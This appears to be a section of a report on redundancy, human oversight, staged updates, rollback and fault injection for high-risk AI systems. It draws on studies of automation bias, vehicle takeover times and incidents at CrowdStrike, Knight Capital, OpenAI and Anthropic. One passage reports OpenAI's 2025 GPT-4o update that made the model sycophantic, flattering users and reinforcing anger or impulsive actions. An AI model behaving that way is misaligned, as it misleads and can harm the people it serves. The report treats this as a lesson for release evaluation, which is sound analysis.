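Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which looks for a similar tendency in language models, describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes in people: errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it.

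The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI.

Professionals may be less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Among the nine, the evidence was much weaker in studies with such experts than in those with paid online participants, who had little reason to check the advice carefully.

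Automation bias matters for redundancy because it makes the reviewer's errors depend on the model's. Suppose a credit model is wrong on 5% of applications and a loan officer working alone is wrong on 10%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.5% of applications. If the officer sees the model's answers and accepts half of the wrong ones, both are wrong on 2.5%, five times as many, even though the officer is no less skilled. Models that share errors cause the same problem, but here the provider creates part of it by showing the officer the model's answer.

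Workload can make this worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to attend to. An agency that rushes its reviews to clear a backlog would therefore weaken its checks just when the system has given it reason for doubt. The evidence on time pressure alone is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, concludes that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

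Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness does not give a reviewer an independent opinion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists more practical measures. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the recommendation and give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Managers can keep the workload low enough for reviewers to think, and audit a sample of cases in which the reviewer agreed with the model.

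### Judging before seeing the output

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested the first of these measures with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight gave a provisional answer first, then saw the output and could change that answer.

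When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who had its output from the start marked the finding as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgment before seeing it. The table gives their accuracy on findings that radiologists usually agree on.

| When the radiologist saw the AI's output | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
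| From the start | 96% | 62% |
| After a provisional answer | 94% | 66% |

Judging first seems to have made the radiologists slightly better at resisting wrong advice and slightly worse at using right advice, but with so few participants the gap between 62% and 66% could be due to chance. In both groups accuracy was far lower when the AI was wrong. Automation bias can hardly explain this in the second group, because its members changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers after seeing the AI's. More likely, some X-rays were hard for both people and the AI. Hiding the AI's output prevents it from influencing people, but they will still tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases as the AI.

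The small number of changes may also mean that people who have committed themselves to an answer ignore good advice. Across all findings, the AI alone was right 94% of the time, while the radiologists were right 91% of the time if they saw its output from the start and 90% if they judged first. The researchers chose X-rays on which experts disagreed, so results might differ for ordinary cases. Still, a provider that uses independent judgements should have someone else settle disagreements with the AI. This could add considerable work, because the final answers of the radiologists who judged first still differed from the AI's on 11% of findings.

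Judging first did not noticeably lengthen the reviews, although review times varied widely between radiologists. It may add more time in work where the model's output normally saves the reviewer from reading a long file.

### When a handover comes too late

Some systems rely on a person to take over within seconds. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself while the driver does something else, such as watching a video, and alerts the driver to take control when it reaches the limit of what it can handle.

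*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on such handovers. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate action, typically turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. In one cited analysis of 520 cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Data from four manufacturers' vehicles gave an average of 1.14 seconds.

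An average is a poor basis for a safety limit because some drivers take much longer. Researchers often allow 7 seconds between the request and the car reaching its limit. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 233 metres in that time. If the limit is a stationary obstacle and the driver brakes at 8 m/s², stopping takes about 69 metres, so the driver has to start braking within 4.9 seconds. The average driver would manage this easily, but a driver who took 6 seconds would hit the obstacle.

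The driver's first action may also be a bad one. A driver may brake before understanding why the car gave up control, or swerve into another vehicle. Liang and colleagues compare recommendations ranging from 5 to 15 seconds, and two of the studies they review raise doubts about whether 7 seconds is enough. But drivers may mistake very early requests for false alarms. Liang and colleagues therefore propose predicting how long the driver will need in the current situation and adding a margin.

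A person counts as a fallback only if the time available is longer than a slow but competent person needs to notice the problem, understand it and act. If a car travelling at 120 km/h detects an obstacle only 100 metres ahead, the driver has to start braking within about 0.9 seconds. That is shorter than both average takeover times above, so the car has to start braking on its own, before it knows whether the driver has responded. Likewise, if a grid operator has only ten seconds to prevent an overload, the backup is the automatic relay, and the operator can take over once the relay has made the situation safe.

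### When people correct the machine

The strongest evidence for human fallback comes from a technical fault in a child-protection service. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of possible neglect or abuse needs an investigation. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores the risk to the child from 1 to 20. The county later found that database errors had fed wrong values, often zeros, into some of the calculations. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

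Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the workers sent almost 60% of the underestimated ones for investigation, and about 30% of the others. They evidently noticed signs of danger that the score had missed. The later investigations support their judgement, since more than half of the underestimated cases they sent on led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

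The workers were less effective at catching scores that were too high. The tool marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and a worker who wanted to close one needed a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 66% of the cases with this label and 57% of those that had received it by mistake. Some of these investigations may have been justified for other reasons, but the workers did not catch every error. Many of the errors were also small, so the study is limited evidence of how people would cope with scores that were badly wrong in most cases.

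The workers had information that the tool lacked. They had spoken to the caller, and they could open the county's records, which still held the correct values. Their task was also different, because they had to decide whether a visit was appropriate now, while the tool predicted, among other things, whether the authorities would later remove a child from home. A caseworker or recruiter can similarly ask for a missing document or notice that an applicant belongs in a different programme.

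A person can also explain the decision to the family, defend it to a supervisor and correct it. Being accountable in this way may improve the decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which accountability reduced automation bias.

The researchers attribute the workers' success partly to conditions that another organisation could easily lose. The workers had time to look at the original records and were free to disagree with the score. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and the researchers could not tell whether people hired later would do as well. The study looked back at past decisions and did not vary these conditions, so it cannot show how much each one mattered.

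A benefits agency that wants the same protection should keep claimants' records on a system that staff can use when the model is down. It should let caseworkers overrule the model with no more approvals than they need to agree with it. It also has to keep them in practice. The caseworkers who can handle 250 claims a day but receive only 200 could use the spare time to decide 50 randomly chosen ordinary claims without seeing the model's answers. This would also give the agency independent decisions to compare with the model's. The agency could suspend the practice after an outage, when caseworkers need that time for the backlog.

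## Shadow deployment, staged updates and rollback of models

When an update makes a model worse, engineers can return to the version it replaced, in what is called a rollback. The old version can serve as a backup because it lacks the faults that the update introduced, which extra copies of the new version would share. It does not protect against mistakes that both versions make.

Before an update, the provider freezes a version that it knows to work, so that it can roll back to it if necessary. It then runs the new version in shadow, which means on live inputs but without letting its outputs take effect. If the new version compares well with the frozen one, the provider begins a staged update, releasing the new version to a small share of cases and widening the release only while no fault appears.

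| Stage | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on stored cases | Known kinds of error | Anything the stored cases do not contain |
| Shadow run | Crashes, unreadable inputs, changed decisions on live cases | How people respond to the new outputs |
| Small release | Reactions of users, effects on other systems | Small increases in error, harm to small groups, late outcomes |
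| Full release with monitoring | Rare faults and faults under heavy load | Wrong decisions whose outcome nobody records |

### What to freeze

A model's output depends on more than its weights, the numbers set during training. A provider that restores the old weights but leaves the rest of the system in its new state creates an untested combination.

| Component | What can go wrong if the rollback leaves the new one in place |
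|---|---|
| Preprocessing | The old model expects yearly income and receives monthly income |
| Prompts | Instructions tuned for the new model confuse the old one |
| Thresholds | The old model gives higher scores, so the new cut-off lets more people through |
| Data formats | The old program misreads a field that now has another meaning |
| Search indexes | The old model cannot use the numbers with which the new one catalogued the documents |
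| User instructions | Staff interpret the old scores by the new manual |

The same applies to any monitor that the provider has fitted to one version, such as a probe that estimates confidence.

In the spring of 2026, users of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code reported that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes in the software around the models. Restoring older model weights would not have corrected any of them. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. On 26 March it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to keep answers short. Anthropic reversed or fixed these changes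 on 7, 10 and 20 April.

The changes affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like random variation. A provider can make such faults easier to trace by giving the bundle of components one version number and logging which version handled each case.

A line in Anthropic's system prompt passed several weeks of internal testing even though it made performance worse. Anthropic discovered the problem only when it removed lines from the prompt to measure their effect and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed that the line had caused a 3% drop. A one-line change to a prompt can therefore need the same release stages as a new model.

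### The shadow run

A bank that runs a new credit model in shadow will soon notice if the model crashes, responds too slowly or approves far more people than the old one. No applicant's loan depends on the new model's answers yet. The bank has to pay for the extra computing, and it needs a legal basis for processing the applicants' data a second time.

Shadow running also makes errors easier to count, because both versions receive the same applications. When two versions disagree on a yes/no decision, exactly one of them is right, so staff only need to check the disagreements. Suppose the versions disagree on 300 of 10,000 applications. Loan officers review those 300 without knowing which version gave which answer, and they agree with the old version 200 times and the new one 100 times. If the officers are right, the new version makes 100 more errors than the old one, which raises the error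 rate by one percentage point. This review misses applications that both versions misjudge, but those do not affect the choice between the two.

Real outcomes can settle only the disagreements in which the old version approved the loan, since a refused applicant has nothing to repay.

A shadow run cannot show how people would respond to the new model's outputs, because they never see them. Recruiters might trust a new ranking too much, or ignore it because they find its explanations tedious. In a chatbot, the user's second message replies to the old model's answer, so the shadow model continues a conversation that the old model shaped. In a vehicle, the old controller steers, so the new one is never tested in the situations that its own steering would have led to.

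### How many cases a comparison needs

Once the new version decides real cases, each applicant gets an answer from only one version. The comparison then takes many more labelled cases, meaning cases with known right answers. The number needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good versions will appear to differ in only 5% of such tests. The value 0.84 gives a power of 80%, which means that the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five.

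The provider needs about 3,800 labelled cases per version to distinguish an error rate of 3% from one of 2%, but only about 135 per version to distinguish 10% from 2%. In a shadow run, detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 2,350 applications if the versions disagree on 3% of them, and staff need to check only the 70 or so disagreements.

If a bank receives 10,000 applications a month and gives 5% of them to the new version, that version decides 500 a month and would need more than seven months to decide 3,800. The bank could detect an error rate of 10% in little more than a week, but only if it knew by then which decisions were wrong. In credit and hiring, mistakes often take longer to discover, because a borrower may take months to miss a payment and an employer may take as long to judge a new employee. Until then, the bank has to rely on substitutes, such as the approval rate or a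 random sample of applications that loan officers decide again.

Error rates are also hard to measure for small groups. If 2% of applicants are self-employed, the 500 monthly cases include about ten of them, too few to distinguish an error rate of 40% from one of 60%.

Testing for a difference at ten evenly spaced points, instead of once at the end, raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%. The provider should therefore decide beforehand how often to test, and use a stricter threshold for each test than it would for a single test.

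### A small release and its stop criteria

During the release, the provider monitors the update against stop criteria, which are limits set in advance for halting or reversing it. The most useful criteria detect major faults within minutes, while few cases are affected.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update without staging it. The update crashed millions of Windows devices, The Hacker News (2024) reports. CrowdStrike's program runs on customers' computers and regularly receives files with rules for detecting new attacks. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file sent that day required the program to read a 21st input value when only 20 existed, which crashed the computer.

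CrowdStrike's validation software was also written for 21 values, so it had approved the file. Earlier files of the same type had worked, but they accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it. The company's preliminary review, which Publicnow (2024) reposted, lists those earlier successes among the reasons for releasing the file.

A model update can crash its host in the same way that a CrowdStrike file, which contained no AI model, crashed millions of computers. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one computer in a thousand, it would have crashed thousands instead. The company now sends such files to successive groups of computers, with a waiting period after each group, and lets customers choose when to receive them.

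Staging helps less when the provider does not measure the fault. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and could reinforce their anger or encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the evaluations before release generally looked good and a small group of users seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because of the users' positive reactions. In an earlier statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

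People often like being agreed with, so a test of whether users like an answer can favour a model that agrees too readily. A bank would make a similar mistake if it used applicants' satisfaction as a stop criterion for a credit model, since satisfaction rises whenever the model approves more people.

OpenAI also rolled out the update too quickly for monitoring to limit the harm. It began the rollout on 24 April, finished the next day, and only then spent two days monitoring the update's performance.

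An average can hide a severe fault that affects only a few cases. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the infrastructure that runs its Claude models. From 5 August 2025, one bug sent about 0.8% of the requests for one model to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine change in how the company distributed requests later raised this share to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic normally deploys changes to small groups first and runs evaluations, but these checks did not catch the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

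Suppose, for illustration, that the error rate was 10% for misrouted requests and 2% for all others. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate would have risen only from 2% to 2.06%. Detecting that rise would take about 760,000 labelled cases from before the change and as many from after it, whereas comparing the affected servers directly with the others would take about 135 cases from each group. A provider should therefore calculate its stop criteria for each type of server and each group of applicants as well as overall, although more comparisons also mean more false alarms.

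### Going back

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012, and an attempted rollback worsened the failure. The US securities regulator set out the events in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013):

1. From 27 July, Knight installed new code on its order-routing servers in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight.
2. The new code reused a flag, a yes/no marker on an order, that had once activated an old function called Power Peg.
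3. On 1 August, customers' orders arrived with the flag. Seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg.
4. Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares years earlier, without retesting Power Peg. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests.
5. Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven correct servers. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started there too.

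In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades. The old code had been harmless only while no order carried the flag. To roll back safely, Knight would also have had to restore the old order format or block the flagged orders.

The staged installation could not reveal the fault, because the trading programme that used the flag did not start until 1 August. A simple stop criterion could have limited the loss, but Knight had no control that compared orders leaving the router with orders entering it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

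Removing code needs its own tests, like any other change. In 2025, one of Anthropic's bugs surfaced after the company removed a workaround it believed it no longer needed. The workaround had hidden a deeper fault, which sometimes produced completely wrong results when the system selected the most probable next words.

Rollbacks also take time. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm quickly, then started a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. CrowdStrike withdrew its file on the day of the crash, but computers that kept crashing could not reliably download a correction, so customers had to repair many of them by hand. By 29 July, about 99% of the Windows installations were online again.

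Other systems may depend on the version that the provider withdraws. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hospital where one system rates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set its alarm thresholds. An update that improves the ratings can make the alarms less reliable. If the hospital then adjusts the alarms to the new ratings, a rollback can make them less reliable again.

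A rollback does not correct decisions that the faulty version has already made. The provider still has to find them in its stored records and reopen them.

### When the old version is unsafe

A version that worked well a year ago may be unsafe now because conditions have changed. A benefits system from last December may apply last year's rates, and a credit model from before a recession may underestimate how many borrowers will lose their jobs. The provider should therefore set an expiry date for each backup version. It can extend that date if it keeps the old version running in shadow after the update, checks its answers on current cases and practises switching back to it.

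If the update closed a security hole, a rollback reopens it, perhaps after attackers have learned of it from the update. The provider can prevent this by adding the security fix to the old version. CrowdStrike did something similar when it also prepared its correction for older releases of its program. However, an old model with a new fix is another combination that needs testing.

A provider that uses another company's model may be unable to roll back an update, because the weights stay on the supplier's servers and the supplier can retire the old version. Keeping the old prompt is then of little use, since the provider tuned it for the retired model. The contract should state how long the supplier will keep the old model available after an update. After that date, the provider needs another fallback, such as fixed rules or trained staff. If neither the old nor the new model is safe, the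 system has to stop and the default for an outage applies.

### When an update counts as a substantial modification

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it undergoes a conformity assessment to establish that it meets the Act's requirements. Providers of most Annex III systems carry out the assessment themselves. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification.

Under Article 3(23), a change made after a system has gone on the market or into service is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The same retraining can therefore be a substantial modification for one provider but not for another, depending on what each planned and how the retraining affects the system.

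Schnurr identifies several changes to a CV-screening tool that may or may not count as substantial. An employer might retrain the tool on the latest twelve months of applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off through the supplier's own settings. The supplier might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. If the employer makes a substantial change, Article 25 makes the employer the provider of the modified system. Schnurr wrote the paper for a think tank, CERRE, in a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or advised. Such companies benefit from a narrow reading of "substantial", but the difficulties he describes follow from the Act's own wording.

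Article 43(4) expressly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented, but only for systems that continue to learn in use. The provider of a model that stays fixed between updates can rely on Article 3(23) instead, because a planned change does not meet its definition of a substantial modification. Neither article specifies how detailed the plan must be. A plan that names the data source, the tests, the minimum accuracy for each group and the stop criteria would be much easier to defend than a promise to retrain every quarter, which gives an authority little to check.

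Schnurr points to the Commission's Blue Guide on product rules, under which a new assessment does not require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

Shadow deployment and staged updates raise a separate legal problem. Article 2(8) exempts testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, Article 60 permits such testing under conditions that generally include the informed consent of the people concerned and the ability to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. Schnurr asks whether these rules cover tests that give a new version to some users. The Act is unclear on this, and on whether they cover a shadow run on live applications. The problem matters less for an update already covered by the original assessment, since the provider could release it to everyone.

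### Whether a rollback needs a new assessment

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider its system non-compliant must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Rolling back to a compliant version is one way to bring a system into conformity, though the article does not mention it.

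A rollback changes a system on the market, so it too has to pass the test in Article 3(23). The table applies that test to different cases.

| Version that the provider restores | Is a new assessment needed? |
|---|---|
| One that the current assessment names as a fallback | No, because the provider planned the change |
| One that passed an assessment, after a routine update | Probably not, if it still complies |
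| One that passed an assessment, after a substantial modification | The Act gives no clear answer |
| Old weights with new prompts, formats or security fixes | Yes, if the provider did not plan the combination and it affects compliance |

The third case is uncertain because the Act treats a substantially modified system as a new one. A provider could argue that it is only putting the earlier system back into use, with its earlier assessment. An authority could reply that the rollback is a change to the new system that the new system's assessment did not cover. A provider can avoid the dispute by naming the old version as a fallback in the new assessment and stating its accuracy and the last date it may be used.

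A system that is exempt because it was on the market before the high-risk rules started to apply can lose that exemption through a significant design change. The Act also leaves unclear whether the system regains the exemption if the provider makes such a change in 2028 and then returns to the old design.

Urgency does not remove the need for a conformity assessment. Article 46 lets an authority authorise a system without one for exceptional reasons, such as protecting life and health, but a fault in a CV-ranking system would almost certainly not qualify. If neither the new version nor the old one is lawful, disabling the system may be the only immediate option.

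After a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that involves changing the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The provider should also keep a complete copy of the faulty version and its logs when it rolls back.

Schnurr reports that the Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the draft guidance the Commission published in May 2026 covers only which systems count as high-risk, and that guidance on the duties themselves will follow.

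## Testing the backup, and how redundancy can cause harm

A backup that a company rarely uses can break without anyone noticing, which engineers call a hidden failure. An expired password or a changed data format may disable it months before the main system fails, and staff then discover the fault only when they need the backup. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, a paper on redundancy in aviation, gives the example of the Boeing 737's rudder control. Its backup slide rarely moved, so US regulators warned in 1995 that it could fail undetected and leave the aircraft one more failure away from disaster.

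### Hidden failures and test intervals

If a backup suffers hidden failures at a rate of λ per year and engineers test it every τ years, the average share of time for which it is broken without anyone knowing is approximately

λτ/2

A backup with failure rate λ, tested at intervals of τ, has a chance of about λτ of failing between two tests. The failure is equally likely at any moment, so on average the backup has been broken for half the interval when the test reveals it. The backup is therefore unavailable about λτ/2 of the time. At 0.1 failures a year, that is 5% with yearly tests and about 0.4% with monthly tests.

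Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* derives the formula for a backup that fails at a constant rate and is as good as new after each test. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the British safety regulator HSE, adds two conditions. Repairs must be short compared with the test interval, and real emergencies must be much rarer than tests, because otherwise an emergency will reveal the fault before a test does.

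Nearly every test of the backup will pass. If the backup is tested monthly and fails an average of 0.1 times a year, staff will run about 120 tests over ten years for each fault they find, so a manager may well conclude that the tests are a waste of time.

Running a partial test more often has limited benefit, because it still misses some faults. HSE gives the example of a valve that fails 0.016 times a year and that engineers can fully test only every four years, which leaves it unavailable 3.2% of the time. Adding a quarterly partial test that catches just over half of the failures cuts this to 1.5%. Running the partial test every hour would still leave 1.4%, all of it from faults that only the full test reveals. An automatic check that a standby server responds is also a partial test, because it will not reveal faults such as the model on that server now receiving incomes in the wrong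 currency.

Testing can itself make the backup unavailable. If each test takes it out of service for four hours, monthly testing makes it unavailable about 0.5% of the time, in addition to the 0.4% from hidden failures. Daily testing would almost eliminate downtime from hidden failures but take the backup out of service for a sixth of every day.

The formula suits parts that fail at random at a steady rate. A stored model rarely fails that way, but the data, passwords and suppliers it depends on change, so a provider should test after every such change as well as on a schedule. The formula also leaves out errors the backup has made from the start, which more frequent tests with the same inputs will never find.

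### Drills for an AI system

Engineers test fallbacks by deliberately causing faults and observing the response, a method called fault injection. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) cites research in which badly written error-handling caused up to 92% of critical failures. Error-handling code therefore deserves at least as much testing as other code.

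| Drill | How to cause the fault | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | Delete the income from copies of real applications | The system asks for it or refers the case, and does not treat a blank as zero |
| Corrupted inputs | Swap currencies, shift dates, cut files short | A range or consistency check stops the case |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Submit a new file format or a group absent from the training data | The monitor refers more cases than usual |
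| Loss of the model supplier | Block the connection; separately, slow it down | The system switches within the time limit |
| Switch under load | Disable the main model at the busiest hour's volume | The backup keeps up with the queue |
| Return to normal | Restore the main model while cases are still arriving | The system loses no case and decides none twice |

A supplier that responds slowly can be harder to handle than one that has stopped responding, because the system keeps waiting for answers. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can inject delays and missing-tool errors, and it marks the affected steps in the log so that engineers can tell staged faults from real ones. The tianpan.co engineering blog post *Your Fallback Path Is the Only Untested Code in Production* (2026) recommends checking that the switch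 responds to the right signal within seconds, and that the fallback's delays and costs do not cause a second failure.

Returning to normal operation needs its own drill because some actions may be half finished. Programmers often make actions idempotent, meaning that repeating one has the same effect as doing it once. This prevents a benefits system from paying a claimant twice when it retries a payment, but the system must still find any claimant who was never paid. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), a fault-injection study of AI agents, draws this distinction in its title.

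A drill may not show whether a backup will work in a real failure. Amazon almost never uses fallbacks in its large computer systems, as one of its engineers explains in A Nickel's Worth's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019). AWS's published guidance of the same title gives one reason. An engineer can make a single request for memory fail and watch the program try another method, but in real use the whole machine may be running out of memory, and the other method would probably fail too.

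A provider can get more realistic evidence by sending a small share of ordinary cases through the backup every day, which would reveal a broken backup within hours. This is fair to applicants only if the backup performs about as well as the main model. A cruder fallback, such as a few fixed rules, should run on copies of live cases instead.

### What to measure

Each drill should record how long the system took to detect the fault, how long it took to switch to the fallback, how good the fallback's decisions were, and how long the return to normal took. A single figure for "downtime" would not show which of these needs work.

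For example, a credit service might receive ten applications a minute. In a drill, it takes four minutes to detect the loss of its supplier and one more to switch to the fallback, so 50 applicants wait for an answer. The fallback then runs for two hours, including the time needed to return to normal, and decides 1,200 applications. If the fallback gets 6% of them wrong and the main model would have got 3% wrong, the outage causes 36 extra errors.

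A corrupted data feed could also leave the main model running but raise its error rate to 20%. If staff take three days to notice, the fault causes more than 7,000 extra errors, however quickly the system then switches to the backup. For faults of this kind, the provider should focus on detection.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that the switch to a backup is reliable. After 20 drills without a failure, a provider can be 95% confident only that the switch fails less than about 14% of the time.

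### Fault-injection studies of learned components

AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks, cope much better with obvious faults than with plausible wrong data. *AgentCheck* (2026) altered the responses that five agent configurations received from their tools, testing each agent ten times on each of 12 types of fault. The agents passed 184 of 200 runs in which a tool failed to work properly and 184 of 200 with security faults, but only 95 of 200 in which the tool returned poor-quality data. On the data faults, the agent based on DeepSeek passed 29 of 40 runs and the one based on Llama passed 13.

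The gap matters for fallback design because an agent has a reason to switch to another source when it receives an error message, but not when it receives wrong data. A bigger model may not help. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which injected wrong content, delays and badly formed responses, is subtitled "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance".

Ordinary benchmarks rarely cover any of this. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares itself with six earlier agent benchmarks, only one of which injected faults, and only partly.

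Other researchers inject faults inside the model. *GoldenTransformer* (2025) provides tools for corrupting a language model's weights and internal signals at adjustable severity. *TreeFI* (2026) estimates how single flipped bits change a neural network's predictions, but it assumes faults are independent, and real hardware faults may affect several bits at once. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) tests systems that keep learning during operation, including one with triple redundancy. Such systems may be more sensitive to faults than fixed models. These methods help a provider assess random hardware failures, but they do not detect errors the undamaged model makes.

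### The case against redundancy

A backup that passes every drill can still make the whole system less safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled (a failure in one part quickly affects others). Redundancy adds parts and connections, so it makes a system more complex. Downer reports that Perrow thought the Space Shuttle's many backups made its behaviour unpredictable even to its designers.

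Redundancy adds a component that decides when to switch to the backup, and that component usually has no backup of its own. Downer quotes a report to the US aviation regulator, which concludes that such mechanisms "just have to work correctly". If a service is down 0.1% of the time and the new switching software disables both channels 0.2% of the time, the company would be better off without the backup.

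In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned against posting more guards at American nuclear sites, the natural response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. He described three ways redundancy can backfire.

An extra component can destroy the others. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 10% chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is 2.8%. With four it is 3.9%, because the lower risk of losing all power does not make up for the higher risk of an explosion. Boeing used a similar analysis, with realistic figures, to conclude that two engines were safest for its 777.

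People also make less effort when they expect someone else to catch their mistakes, which Sagan calls social shirking. If one reviewer misses 10% of a model's errors, two equally careful and independent reviewers miss 1%. If each relaxes and misses 40%, together they miss 16%, which is worse than one careful reviewer. *Redundancy and Reliability* formally models this effect and finds that the outcome depends on whether the extra checkers outweigh the reduced effort. A similar problem can arise between companies, when a provider relies on the deployer's staff to catch errors and the staff rely on the provider's monitor.

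Finally, a backup can encourage people to take more risk, which Sagan calls overcompensation. His main example, in extracts reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, is the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. Four senior managers at the company that made the booster rockets had wanted to postpone the launch because cold might stiffen a rubber seal. They changed their minds after an official reminded them of the second seal behind it, but the cold affected both. Other explanations include pressure to launch and NASA's gradual acceptance of risk, so the case is not conclusive. An agency would make the same mistake if it installed a monitor and therefore let a model refuse benefits without review.

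Responses to Sagan's argument were mixed. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards differ from machine parts because they affect each other's performance, and thought the point applied far beyond nuclear sites. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought redundancy, as Sagan discussed it, had little relevance to nuclear security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a growing guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but not for overcompensation.

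Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, note that a redundant component generally does reduce the chance of failure, though by less than managers expect when both components face the same stresses.

### The reply from aviation

Airliners are the best evidence in favor of redundancy. They have backups for almost every critical function, and Downer finds that they generally prove as safe in service as regulators predict. But their redundancy has sometimes failed. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747, and they restarted only after the plane had descended out of the cloud. In 1989 shrapnel from an exploding engine disabled all three hydraulic systems of a United Airlines DC-10.

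Aviation uses safeguards beyond spare engines to make it less likely that one failure or mistake will disable them all. Rules require engines to be far apart and to have casings that can contain broken blades. On one three-engined aircraft, the same mechanics left out the same oil seals on every engine. For twin-engined aircraft that fly over wide oceans, airlines must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine.

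Downer argues that the safety record is due largely to long experience and owes little to multiplying failure rates, because regulators have extensive data on earlier aircraft and insist that new designs closely resemble them. Regulators in fields with less experience and faster change have to rely more on the calculations.

A provider of high-risk AI may replace the language model in its CV-ranking system every year, and the old model's record is weak evidence of how the new one will perform. Two models may also share training data, and physically separating them does not remove that connection. The aviation record therefore supports redundancy where a provider can isolate the channels, have different people maintain them and build up years of service data on a stable design. A second language model will rarely meet those conditions, though a standby power supply or a protective relay can.

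### Missed dangers and false stops

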